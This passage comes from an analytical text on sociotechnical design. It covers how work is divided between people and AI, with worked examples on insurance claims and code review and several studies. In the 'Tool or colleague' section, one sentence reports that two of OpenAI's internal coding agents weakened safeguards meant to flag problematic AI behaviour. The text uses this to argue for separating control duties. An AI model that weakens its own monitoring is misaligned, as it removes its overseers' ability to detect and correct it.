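But CAMI and Flat Rock had unions too, so having a union is not enough. Oudhuis and Tengblad think a fairly equal balance of power probably kept improvement work from leading to excessive overtime in the three Swedish plants. The teams there still lost their planning and purchasing tasks. Unions seem better at limiting how hard people work than at preserving their control over the work, perhaps because a limit on overtime is easier to write into an agreement.

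Managers' understanding of "lean" is the hardest of the three causes to isolate. North's head office treated it as a fixed set of tools, and the plant's manager said questioning it would be like swearing in church. Elkem's managers took it to mean stable processes and skilled people to run them. Both companies operated in countries with strong unions, so these different understandings probably mattered. But the type of work may also have had an effect, since North assembled vehicles and Elkem ran furnaces.

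A clearer test would compare two assembly plants with similar products and unions, one where managers enforced the standard lean package and one where they gave teams the kind of freedom teams had at Elkem. Volvo came close to this in the autumn of 1992. Its Gothenburg plant was applying Japanese methods to its assembly line, while Uddevalla was combining kaizen with teams that built whole cars. The two plants took the same number of hours to build a car when Volvo announced that it would close Uddevalla.

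## Dividing tasks between people and AI systems

At Elkem's furnaces, somebody chose which tasks to give to machines and sensors and which to leave to the operators. Designers call this choice task allocation, or function allocation, and psychologists have argued about how to make it since the early 1950s. AI makes the choice harder because it can now do parts of most office jobs, but some much better than others.

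### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and nine co-authors had to suggest how controllers and machines should share the work, so they listed what each did better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
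| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
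| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and gives people the rest. But Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and that cost, training and maintaining people's skills might also matter. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review that found practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other technique. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what firms automate, not as a method for deciding what they should. Their defence is reasonable, since firms do tend to automate a task once a machine performs it better, but it gives a designer little help.

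Among the critics, Clegg and his colleagues pointed out in 1989 that people and machines may do some tasks equally well, or equally badly. Others objected that a task might need to pass back and forth between them during the day. The researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea of fixed strengths and weaknesses, because a new machine changes what the people around it are good at.

The list is also out of date, because AI systems now recognise images and speech, recall facts from enormous stores of text and infer general rules from examples. These abilities make up half of the left-hand column. A firm that followed the list would have to reallocate its work with every new model, and its employees' jobs would shrink each time.

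### What people are left with

In *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, Grote, Waefler and colleagues criticise three ways of allocating tasks: leaving people whatever has not been automated, Fitts-style comparison of people and machines, and giving each task to whichever does it more cheaply. The first can produce a hotel receptionist who deals only with lost bookings and angry guests. Their main objection is that none of these methods sets out to create a good job. Comparison can even create an impossible one. Suppose engineers automate the control of a chemical process because people react too slowly, and then ask a person to supervise the controls and step in when they fail. That person has to judge, in real time, a process that the engineers had already decided was too fast for people.

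In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers who automate the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because the operator loses practice and no longer follows the process closely. She also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour a screen on which very little happens.

Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from aviation. Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, report that autopilots made flying safer until pilots became too detached from what the aircraft was doing. Some pilots then had accidents because they lost track of which mode the autopilot was in and reacted wrongly. Studies also found that pilots' manual flying had deteriorated, and aviation authorities recommended regular flying by hand and repeated simulator training.

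Parker and Grote also cite a 1990 study of automated manufacturing equipment by Wall, Clegg and others. Performance and well-being were worse where operators only watched the machines and specialists dealt with problems than where operators dealt with problems themselves. The difference was greatest on equipment with many disturbances. Wall and Clegg had earlier found that self-managing groups in a factory had no demonstrable effect on performance, so the benefit of letting workers deal with problems themselves may depend on how often problems occur.

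### Allocation that people can adjust

The sociotechnical alternative is complementary allocation, which divides tasks to achieve results that neither person nor machine could achieve alone. Clegg included it among his principles. Grote and colleagues developed the idea into KOMPASS, a Swiss method with criteria for three levels of design.

The first level is the interaction between person and machine, where the criteria are transparency, dynamic coupling, decision authority and flexibility. A pharmacist with a dispensing robot, for example, should be able to see why the robot has set a prescription aside (transparency). They should also be able to let it run alone overnight or work with it packet by packet (dynamic coupling), decide whether it may substitute an equivalent drug (decision authority), and take tasks back on a quiet afternoon (flexibility). The second level is the job, where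 the criteria include a complete task with some planning, contact with other people and chances to learn. The third is the work system, where the group should have the skills and autonomy to correct disturbances where they arise.

Grote and colleagues developed these criteria partly in response to the criticism that sociotechnical design usually fits the organisation around technology already chosen. A pharmacy, for example, can write the criteria into the specification before it buys a robot.

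Adjustable allocation can also improve results. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Parker and Grote, people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts trusted it more, performed better and were more satisfied with the work. This result may not hold outside a forecasting study, though, and a person who can overrule a good system can also make its results worse.

### Uneven abilities

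AI performance can vary widely between kinds of work within one organisation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured the agents its own researchers use, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a task over many steps. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users.

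Both figures count only tasks that the agents finished without human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the remaining 75% of the coding tasks as failures, but some of them may have needed only a single correction. The figures therefore show how often a person had to step in, which is what a designer needs to know.

Whether to delegate also depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 79%, delegating takes an average of 30 + 0.21 × 180, or about 68 minutes. At 25% it takes 165 minutes, slightly less than doing the task without the agent. If instructing and checking take an hour, the averages rise to 98 and 195 minutes, so delegating at a 25% success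 rate wastes time. These averages hold only if the researcher notices every failure, which is less likely for complicated code.

OpenAI's agents took over the monitoring that the leftover approach used to assign to people. This division seems sensible given Bainbridge's point that people can monitor attentively for only about half an hour, provided someone who understands training runs responds to the alarm.

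Any division of tasks between people and AI systems will soon need revising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that coding agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents.

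Other firms are still working out where AI helps. MIT Sloan describes research at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, which found that generative AI can disappoint when firms fail to use it where it would add value, use it where it performs badly, or overuse it. A company could make all three mistakes at once if it allocated AI by department instead of by task. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT paper also based on more than 20 companies, finds that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, but that its effect on the quality of their jobs is still largely unclear.

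### Checking 1,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer illustrates how the division of tasks affects staff time and errors. Its AI system drafts 1,000 claims decisions a day, of which 40 (4%) are wrong. Having people check every draft, at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours a day, the work of four or five people. If they caught 70% of the errors, they would correct 28 and miss 12.

A designer who allocates work task by task would first find out which of the AI's drafts are wrong. Suppose 800 of the claims are routine, such as a cracked windscreen, and the AI gets 1% of them wrong (8 errors). The other 200 are unusual, with missing documents or a disputed cause, and the AI gets 16% of them wrong (32 errors). Clerks working without AI take 5 minutes over a routine claim and get 1% wrong. They take 10 minutes over an unusual claim and get 3% wrong.

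| Design | Staff hours a day | Wrong decisions a day | What the staff practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every claim without AI | 100 | 14 | The whole job |
| Staff check every AI draft | 33 | 12 | Finding faults in drafts |
| Staff check only the unusual drafts | 7 | 18 | Finding faults in difficult drafts |
| AI decides routine claims, staff decide unusual ones | 33 | 14 | Difficult decisions |
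| The same, but staff also decide 40 of the routine claims | 37 | 14 | Difficult decisions and some routine ones |

Checking every draft lets through the fewest errors, but clerks spend most of the time checking drafts that are already correct. They take 27 hours to check the 800 routine drafts and find fewer than six errors, or nearly five hours per error. In the unusual drafts, they find an error every 18 minutes. If a clerk's time costs £40 an hour, each routine error costs about £190 to catch, so checking the routine drafts is worthwhile only if the average error in them costs the insurer or its customer more than that.

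The 70% catch rate is also optimistic for the long run. A checker finds one wrong draft in every 25, and every draft has a plausible answer filled in, so attention is likely to drift. After a few years of checking, clerks may also lose the experience that lets them recognise a bad decision. If the catch rate falls below 65%, checking every claim lets through more errors than splitting the claims by type, for the same number of hours.

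The split has its own weaknesses. A person or a program has to sort the claims, and if 20 of the 200 unusual ones are sorted as routine, the number of wrong decisions rises from 14 to about 17. Clerks also used to learn on routine claims, and under the split newcomers would have to start with the difficult ones.

The last row of the table deals with part of this. Staff decide 40 routine claims a day without seeing the AI's drafts, and the insurer then compares their decisions with the drafts. This takes just over three hours a day. It gives beginners some practice, and over 20 working days it tests the AI on 800 claims. At the expected error rate, the comparison should turn up about 8 AI mistakes. If it turns up 24, something has changed in the claims or the software.

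The split takes 27 more hours than checking only the unusual drafts and avoids about four more errors, which is hard to justify on hours and errors alone. It makes sense if the insurer expects catch rates to fall, wants to keep people who can decide difficult claims, or thinks a mistake on such a claim does serious harm.

None of the five designs removes the cause of the errors. An analyst looking for variances would ask why the AI gets so many unusual claims wrong, and might find that claimants misunderstand one question on the form. If a clearer form halved the errors on unusual claims, staff who checked every draft would let through 7 errors instead of 12 in the same amount of time.

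### Who answers for the errors

A clerk who checks 225 drafts in seven and a half hours has two minutes for each, which is enough to read a draft but hardly enough to reopen the file. The clerk lets through about three errors a day. Parker and Grote argue that people should be accountable for a process only if they can understand, predict and influence it. An insurer that disciplines the clerk for those errors is making the clerk take the blame for a process that somebody else designed.

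Some writers would therefore move accountability to the designers and to the organisation that runs the system. Others would fully automate very complex systems. In one experiment by Itoh and Inagaki, a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two designs that gave them the final say. This suggests that a human veto does not always add safety, though the evidence comes from a single experiment.

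A veto helps when the person can do better than the machine on the cases at hand, with the time and information available. In the insurer's office, clerks get 3% of unusual claims wrong and the AI gets 16% wrong, but their error rates on routine claims are the same. A clerk's final say is therefore most useful on unusual claims.

### Principles rewritten for AI

Several researchers think the older sociotechnical principles need updating for machines that learn and contribute to decisions. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) proposes nine principles. The last column of the table roughly matches them to earlier ideas.

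| Xu and Gao's principle | What it asks for | Nearest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred joint optimisation | Strengthen people's abilities as well as overall performance | Joint optimisation |
| Human-led collaboration with AI | People lead teams that include AI | |
| Human-led decision-making | AI contributes, but people have the last word | Power and authority, in part |
| Human–AI complementarity | Combine both kinds of intelligence and keep people in key roles | Complementary allocation |
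| Human-guided co-learning | People and AI learn from each other under human supervision | Incompletion, in part |
| Flexibility and adaptability | Prepare for change, and make AI adapt to people | Incompletion |
| Ethical and responsible design | Consider matters such as privacy and fairness from the start | Human values, in part |
| Transparency and explainability | Let users understand how the system reached its output | Visible problems |
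| Systemic design | Design for individuals, organisations, ecosystems and society together | Systemic design |

The newest parts concern shared decisions and learning. A loom or a payroll program did not change its behaviour after installation, so Cherns had no reason to ask who should supervise a machine's learning. Xu and Gao also extend design to "ecosystems" of connected organisations, because the best design for each AI system alone may not be best for all of them together. For example, two delivery firms' software might try to avoid traffic by sending every van down the same side street, which would then become congested. Xu and Gao say the principles still need validation.

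They overstate the contrast with the past when they write that traditional practice fitted the social system around fixed technology. Many projects did this, but Emery's principle of joint optimisation ruled it out.

Their principles also leave unclear which people should have authority over AI. Suppose the insurer's managers set the AI's rules and can overrule any decision, while clerks must accept whatever the system drafts. Humans still lead and make the final decisions, but the clerks have lost the control over their work that Cherns and Clegg wanted workers to have. The principle of control at source would rule out this arrangement, but it is not among the nine.

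Parker and Grote start from the worker's job and examine how technology affects autonomy, use of skills, feedback, relations with other people and the demands of the work. They recommend that firms consider these effects when designing or buying technology, and that public policy support this effort. They also recommend teaching employees, managers and other stakeholders how to design work, in addition to training employees to use new tools.

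The same technology can lead to different jobs. When a hospital introduced a surgical robot, the scrub nurses at first had little to do except prepare the instruments and clean up. Then a trainee surgeon, frustrated at not getting time at the robot's console, asked a senior nurse to take over as assistant. The nurse became so good at it that the hospital's nurses eventually took on a larger role, and the trainees learned more because they could sit beside the surgeon. Nobody had planned this better division of tasks, so another hospital with the same robot might never have found it.

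Parker and Grote also discuss algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets schedules and rates performance. Fitts and his critics assumed that people would decide how to divide the work. Complementary allocation is of little use to workers who cannot change the allocation, such as Uber drivers, who have had to accept rides assigned by an algorithm without knowing the destination or fare.

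*Quality work in the future*, a later paper by Parker, Ballard and colleagues, describes "co-evolving sociotechnical systems", in which the roles of people and technology both keep changing. Cherns had already said that design never ends, but he was thinking of organisations that redesign themselves. An AI supplier can change what a system does overnight, so jobs may have to change before anyone in the organisation has decided to redesign them.

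According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, Parker thinks organisations should design systems to support human oversight and control, rather than provide information about how the algorithms work. This differs in emphasis from Xu and Gao's principle of explainability. A claims clerk probably benefits more from seeing the original documents and being able to hold the payment than from a description of how the model weighs evidence. A regulator investigating unfair decisions may need that description, so the better choice depends on who oversees the system.

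### Tool or colleague

An agent that plans its own steps does not fit neatly into either the technical system or the social one. Alter (2024), in *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, treats it as technology. He describes a hiring system in which one program advertises jobs and arranges interviews, another ranks the applicants, and a manager decides whom to hire. He sees this as partial automation and argues that a firm faces the same design questions whether or not its software uses AI. The firm must decide whether a program should monitor the work, supply information, provide tools for it, control it, share it or do it alone.

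Alter adds that if software handled everything, the hiring system would no longer be sociotechnical, because his definition requires people to perform some of the work. This conclusion is awkward, since employees would still maintain the software and its decisions would still affect applicants.

Hölzle and Haner (2025), in *Human-Centered AI-Paired Work Systems*, argue that AI can be an actor alongside people. Earlier models of work assumed that only humans were intelligent actors, although shepherds and police officers had long worked with dogs that showed some initiative. Hölzle and Haner expect the division of roles to shift from one step of a process to the next, with people perhaps better at noticing a problem and AI at analysing the data. Their smallest unit of analysis is a person, that person's AI assistant and a separate agent for the task. They also cite an experiment in which the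 results depended on how people's personalities matched the simulated personalities of AI agents, a factor that matters much less with a tool such as a drill.

This view gets some support from Trist's contrast between machines and people with purposes of their own, since agents also do unexpected things in pursuit of a goal. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Firms already guard against employees altering the controls on their own work, usually by putting somebody else in charge of those controls, and the same precaution makes sense for agents.

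The case for keeping AI agents in the technical system is mainly about whose interests count. Emery's requirements for a good job concern only people. If agents counted as members of the social system, a firm could replace half a team with software and claim to have preserved the group. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Work* already raises the concern that technology is coming to dominate the social side of work.

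Agents also differ from colleagues in how they fail. An agent that can draft, check and answer letters has several functions, like a miner on the composite panel, but a firm does not gain independent judgement by adding copies of it. Two people who each independently catch 70% of errors together miss 9%, or about 4 of the insurer's 40. Two copies of the same model may both miss the same 12 errors.

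Dutch sociotechnical designers avoided some of this difficulty by refusing to separate the social from the technical. Designers who keep the distinction can treat agents differently for different purposes. A table of variances, like the one for the invented pulp mill, can list an agent among those who notice and correct a fault, because leaving it out would hide how the work is done. When the firm assesses the quality of jobs or decides who answers for a wrong claim, it should consider only people.

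## Changing the organisation around an AI system

Dividing tasks well at one step may not speed up the whole process, because the next step has to handle the output of the first. The best evidence comes from software, where AI has sped up writing code more than the work around it.

### When writing speeds up and reviewing does not

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Splitting work into smaller pieces does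 not explain the rise, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 changes submitted in early 2025.

| Changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
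| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The number of changes people commented on grew only roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the reviewers' extra work went into approving changes without comment, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company still reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, which is reassuring about sudden failures, but reversals are a narrow measure of quality. Developers each submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval, even after allowing for their size.

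AI may not account for the whole doubling. Comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and with that of colleagues in the same month, gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose together. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code projects, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. Developers who adopted the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, clearly in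 two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not easily at all. In a simplified process with one stage and equal weights, output relative to its old level is

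(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times the code and the same human effort, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code it rises by only 26%.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a team that releases once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without changing the count. The figures on app use do not have this weakness, but they leave out software that firms write for themselves.

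The effect of an AI system depends heavily on how the firm using it is organised. Suppose a firm has ten developers who each work eight hours a day. A change takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour.

| Arrangement | Changes a day |
|---|---|
| Before AI, eight people write and two review | 16 |
| With AI, same roles | 16 |
| With AI, all ten write and review | 40 |
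| With AI, all ten write and nobody reviews | 80 |

The tool makes no difference until the firm changes the roles. When all ten people do both jobs, output rises to two and a half times its earlier level, but each person spends half the day reviewing, compared with a fifth of the firm's working time before AI.

### How far the coal-face comparison holds

Like the conventional longwall, the software company counted the output of one step and ignored its effect on the next. On the longwall, fillers whose pay depended on tonnage left coal for the pullers to clear, which was one of the main kinds of made work. At the software company, a developer who spent an afternoon reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to their own total.

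The comparison fails in other ways. The pullers had extra work because somebody had left a job unfinished, whereas review is a normal step that grows with the number of changes. Coal left on the face also stopped the cycle until somebody moved it, but a software firm can accept a change that nobody has read and keep working. Any problems appear later, perhaps when a developer has to alter code that no one understands. The company's reviewers were also developers, which makes them more like the composite crew, whose members might have to work on the face they had left behind.

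In a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, described in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), AI made the first contact and filtered out uninterested customers, so the human sellers dealt only with the rest. Less skilled sellers took longer over each case because the easy ones had gone, and skilled sellers gained most. A manager who planned staffing only from the number of calls would have missed these effects.

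### Involving users before the choices are made

Researchers were applying sociotechnical theory to AI before generative tools arrived. *Rising with the machines* (Makarius and colleagues, 2020) presented an early conceptual model of how employees and AI systems come to work together. It borrowed the idea of socialisation, the process by which newcomers learn how a workplace operates. Later studies provide some evidence on the principles that Cherns and Clegg set out.

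Employee participation is the best-documented organisational change around AI. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies in 2025, all of which had works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. Of the works councils they interviewed, 53% took part in introducing new technology but only 35% in planning it. Firms have usually settled much of what a sociotechnical designer would want to discuss before they introduce a system. Employees accepted AI more readily where they and their works council were involved, though good relations at work could explain both.

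Two other surveys have the same limitation. Gallup, the American polling company, found that employees with more influence over new technology were more likely to be satisfied with their jobs. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* links training and consultation to better outcomes for workers.

*Participatory AI* (2025) describes a project at LEGO, where quality inspectors rotate between jobs and have little time to learn each one. Researchers tried augmented-reality glasses to help the inspectors measure parts. The inspectors rejected the glasses, and the design became a display in the table surface and later a single phone camera on a stand. Their objection changed the equipment itself, which many sociotechnical projects have left as it was. But the researchers chose the AI methods without the inspectors, and nobody studied the system over the long term.

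There is some evidence that employee participation helps firms benefit from new technology. *Technologisation*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that robots raised productivity more in plants with a works council. One of the researchers suggests that works councils make sure the robots suit the plant and the workers get proper training. The data cover robots adopted between 2015 and 2018, so the result may not apply to AI software, which firms can install and replace much faster.

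### Targets and training

The software company fell short of Cherns's principle of support congruence because its target encouraged developers to write code but not to check it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

The target also did little by itself. Submissions rose by only about 9% at the announcement and by about 12% when a developer first used the tools. Most of the estimated gain came later, as developers kept using them. The quarter of developers who used the tools most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may use the tools more, but the pattern suggests that a firm should give people time to learn before it judges them by the target.

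Small firms may struggle to keep what their staff learn. Amanollahnejad, Fosso-Wamba and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Socio-Technical Systems*, interviewed senior managers at 27 small and medium-sized firms in northern England. The head of a hospitality business said that it retrained staff on new systems every season and that half then left. A training budget would not solve this while the jobs gave people little reason to stay.

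The same interviews show that leaving roles undecided can create extra work. A creative firm automated part of its project management without saying who would do what, so some people used the tool while others did the same work by hand. A logistics firm copied a scheduling system from a larger company with slightly different workflows, and the system caused more confusion than improvement. Amanollahnejad and colleagues spoke only to managers and did not measure performance, so their study identifies such problems but does not show how often they occur.

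### Losses during the changeover

The best evidence for Cherns's argument that the changeover itself needs designing comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used government surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, when factories used AI for tasks such as quality control and maintenance. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, with a typical increase in use (one standard deviation) associated with 1.3% lower productivity. Another method, which estimates the effect on plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, gives a loss of 44%. That figure applies to about 3% of the plants and depends on strong assumptions, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

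Firms that already used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and productivity. Some of this advantage may arise because the comparison leaves out firms ruined by adopting AI. Even so, a manager who judged an AI project after six months might cancel one that would have succeeded after three years.

The losses were worst in plants at least 25 years old, and McElheran and colleagues trace about half of those losses to management practices that the plants dropped. Shop-floor employees stopped reviewing performance figures, and fewer of them knew the production targets. The plants failed on both information flow and transition, because they lost a way of using what workers knew before the new system could replace it. A firm could avoid this gap by keeping the old reviews until workers and managers agree that the new system catches the same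 problems.

Plants that made a few products in a continuous flow suffered smaller losses. Elkem's silicon furnaces, where operators gained freedom alongside automation, run the same kind of process. The comparison supports Clegg's view that design depends on circumstances.

### When the model changes every few months

The software company tracked two main AI tools over fifteen months and withdrew one of them. AI developers released three major new versions of their models between September 2025 and February 2026, about one every two and a half months. At that rate, nine or ten new models would come out during a two-year redesign of the kind Dutch sociotechnical consultants ran.

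*From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026) argues that adding AI agents to an old structure makes coordination harder, because tools develop quickly while approval procedures and careers built on individual expertise change slowly. It calls this an alignment gap. The paper proposes an architecture for corporate research departments but does not test it. The small firms' experience is consistent with the argument. An IT company made progress only when it ran small pilots, collected users' opinions quickly and adjusted the system. At a telecoms firm, the AI project stalled almost immediately when the managing director left, much as self-managing groups had faded when they lost their sponsor.

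But an organisation may not need to change every time the model does. At the software company, developers who used AI did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of the three releases, though they continued to gain from accumulated use. Skill in working with the tools seems to carry over from one model to the next. The evidence is weak because few non-users remained for comparison, and a new model could have helped everyone at once.

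Written agreements can allow for change too. *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), published by the CHRO Association, which represents personnel executives, advises employers to write agreements for categories of use instead of named systems, because firms replace their tools. This applies minimal critical specification to a contract. A clause that lets clerks overrule any decision the AI drafts still applies after a change of supplier. A new model may make different mistakes, however, so the agreement should also require a new test whenever the model changes. Agreements specifically about AI are still rare. Among the 160 German companies that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, the number with one rose from 2 to 12.

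### Who sets the standard

AI also revives the argument over whether lean production contradicts, confirms or extends sociotechnical design. Software can now time every task, compare people's methods and assign each worker's next job, which Taylor's specialists could do only with a stopwatch and a clipboard. The same measurements could also help a group find its own problems.

Suppose cameras above a row of packing benches show that sealing a parcel takes 14 seconds at one bench and 9 at the others. If the figures go to a manager, the software may set a target of 9 seconds for everybody and mark the slow packer down. If the figures go to the packers first, the packers may find that the tape dispenser at that bench jams, and replace it. At 600 parcels a day, the new dispenser saves 50 minutes. The packers will be keener to look for the next fault if they have some say in how the firm uses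 that time.

Among German companies that use AI and see higher productivity, 82% reported putting the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70% into less overtime, 47% into less intense work and 40% into staff reductions. These figures are based on managers' own accounts, and companies without works councils might answer differently. Works councils in the survey were more likely than managers to report that AI reduced employees' freedom to decide and made individual performance more visible.

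According to the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, algorithmic management can make managers' decisions more consistent. That would help a worker whose supervisor has favourites. But the evidence from workers is mostly unfavourable. In a Danish survey of trade union members published by the European think tank FEPS, software commonly allocated shifts and tasks, or monitored or rated workers, in warehouses, customer service and telemarketing. Workers under such systems reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and less trust between them and their employers. Firms may have installed the software where work was already closely controlled, so a single survey cannot show how much of this the software caused.

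*Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that these systems can give employers information that workers lack. By contrast, the display boards in Toyota's Takaoka plant showed everyone the same figures.

AI might also weaken one argument for strict standards. Adler and Cole held that a firm can spread only the methods it has standardised. In a study that *AI and jobs* summarises, AI helped novices to work more like the best performers, so software may pass on good methods without anyone writing them into a common work chart. The standard would then be inside the software, however, and workers who could challenge a lean work chart may not know which method the software has learned to recommend.

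Adopting AI conflicted in some ways with lean production in American factories. Stocks of half-finished goods rose after adoption, although lean managers try to reduce them, and the practices that older plants dropped were associated with lean. McElheran and colleagues point out that lean factories respond to actual orders, while many uses of AI depend on forecasts. A sociotechnical designer might welcome the larger stocks as buffers, but they seem to have been a by-product of disruption.

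### The case for taking people out

If people are the bottleneck, a firm can redesign their work or remove them. The software company did some of both, but it used AI for most of the extra reviewing, and the share of changes it reversed did not rise. This seriously challenges sociotechnical theory, because the company reached its target without giving reviewers better jobs.

In the invented firm, skipping human review raises output from 40 changes a day to 80. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 60% of them. Skipping review then raises the number of serious faults that get through from 0.8 a day to 4, so the 40 additional changes bring 3.2 additional faults. This is worthwhile if a fault does less damage than 12 or 13 changes are worth, which may be true for web page layout but not for payment software.

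AI can reduce the number of people a task needs even when a person stays in charge. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI on new product ideas performed as well as pairs without it. This result gives firms a reason to halve their teams, but firms that also want people to learn from colleagues, or to notice when the AI is wrong, have reasons to hesitate.

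Another field experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, supports both sides. Researchers showed some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The start-ups shown this found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, but did not want more employees. Reorganising clearly mattered, as sociotechnical theory predicts, but the start-ups did not have to improve jobs or consult workers to benefit. Much of the gain went to the most successful firms, and start-ups have few established roles to disturb.

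Removing people can also go wrong. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish payments firm Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people again because quality was poor. One well-known reversal is little evidence of how often this happens.

If software can run a step safely from start to finish, joint optimisation is no use in designing that step. A sociotechnical designer can reply that people remain somewhere in the process, as customers, maintainers or the staff who handle complaints. This is true, but it shifts the theory's focus from the jobs it was meant to improve.

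### Few tests of the method

Much sociotechnical writing on AI proposes a framework or describes a single case. Rothwell, in *Integrating artificial intelligence and people*, sets out seven steps for introducing AI and illustrates them with a fictional school system. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) is an insider's account of the unseen labour that keeps an AI system usable. Such an account is useful for finding problems, but it cannot show that a different method would have avoided them. Firms have trouble measuring results too. According to *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 65% of senior leaders struggle to link productivity gains directly to AI.

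The strongest studies come from economists and software researchers, who did not set out to test sociotechnical design. They support the general claim that firms gain most from new technology when they also change how they work. Economists had reached the same conclusion about computers in the 1990s, so this evidence does not favour the sociotechnical method over ordinary reorganisation by managers. The method's more distinctive claims are that workers should share in the design and that good jobs and good results go together. For AI, the evidence for these claims comes mostly from surveys taken at one point in time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the influence of employees' representatives on firms' use of AI as largely unstudied.

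A software company with forty teams could run a fair test of whether teams do better when they reorganise their own work around AI. It would give every team the same AI tools and let twenty, chosen at random, decide who writes, who reviews and what counts as output. After a year it would compare the faults that reached customers, the features that customers used and the staff's ratings of their jobs. To separate the effect of participation from that of reorganisation, managers would have to redesign the work of ten of the other twenty teams without consulting them.
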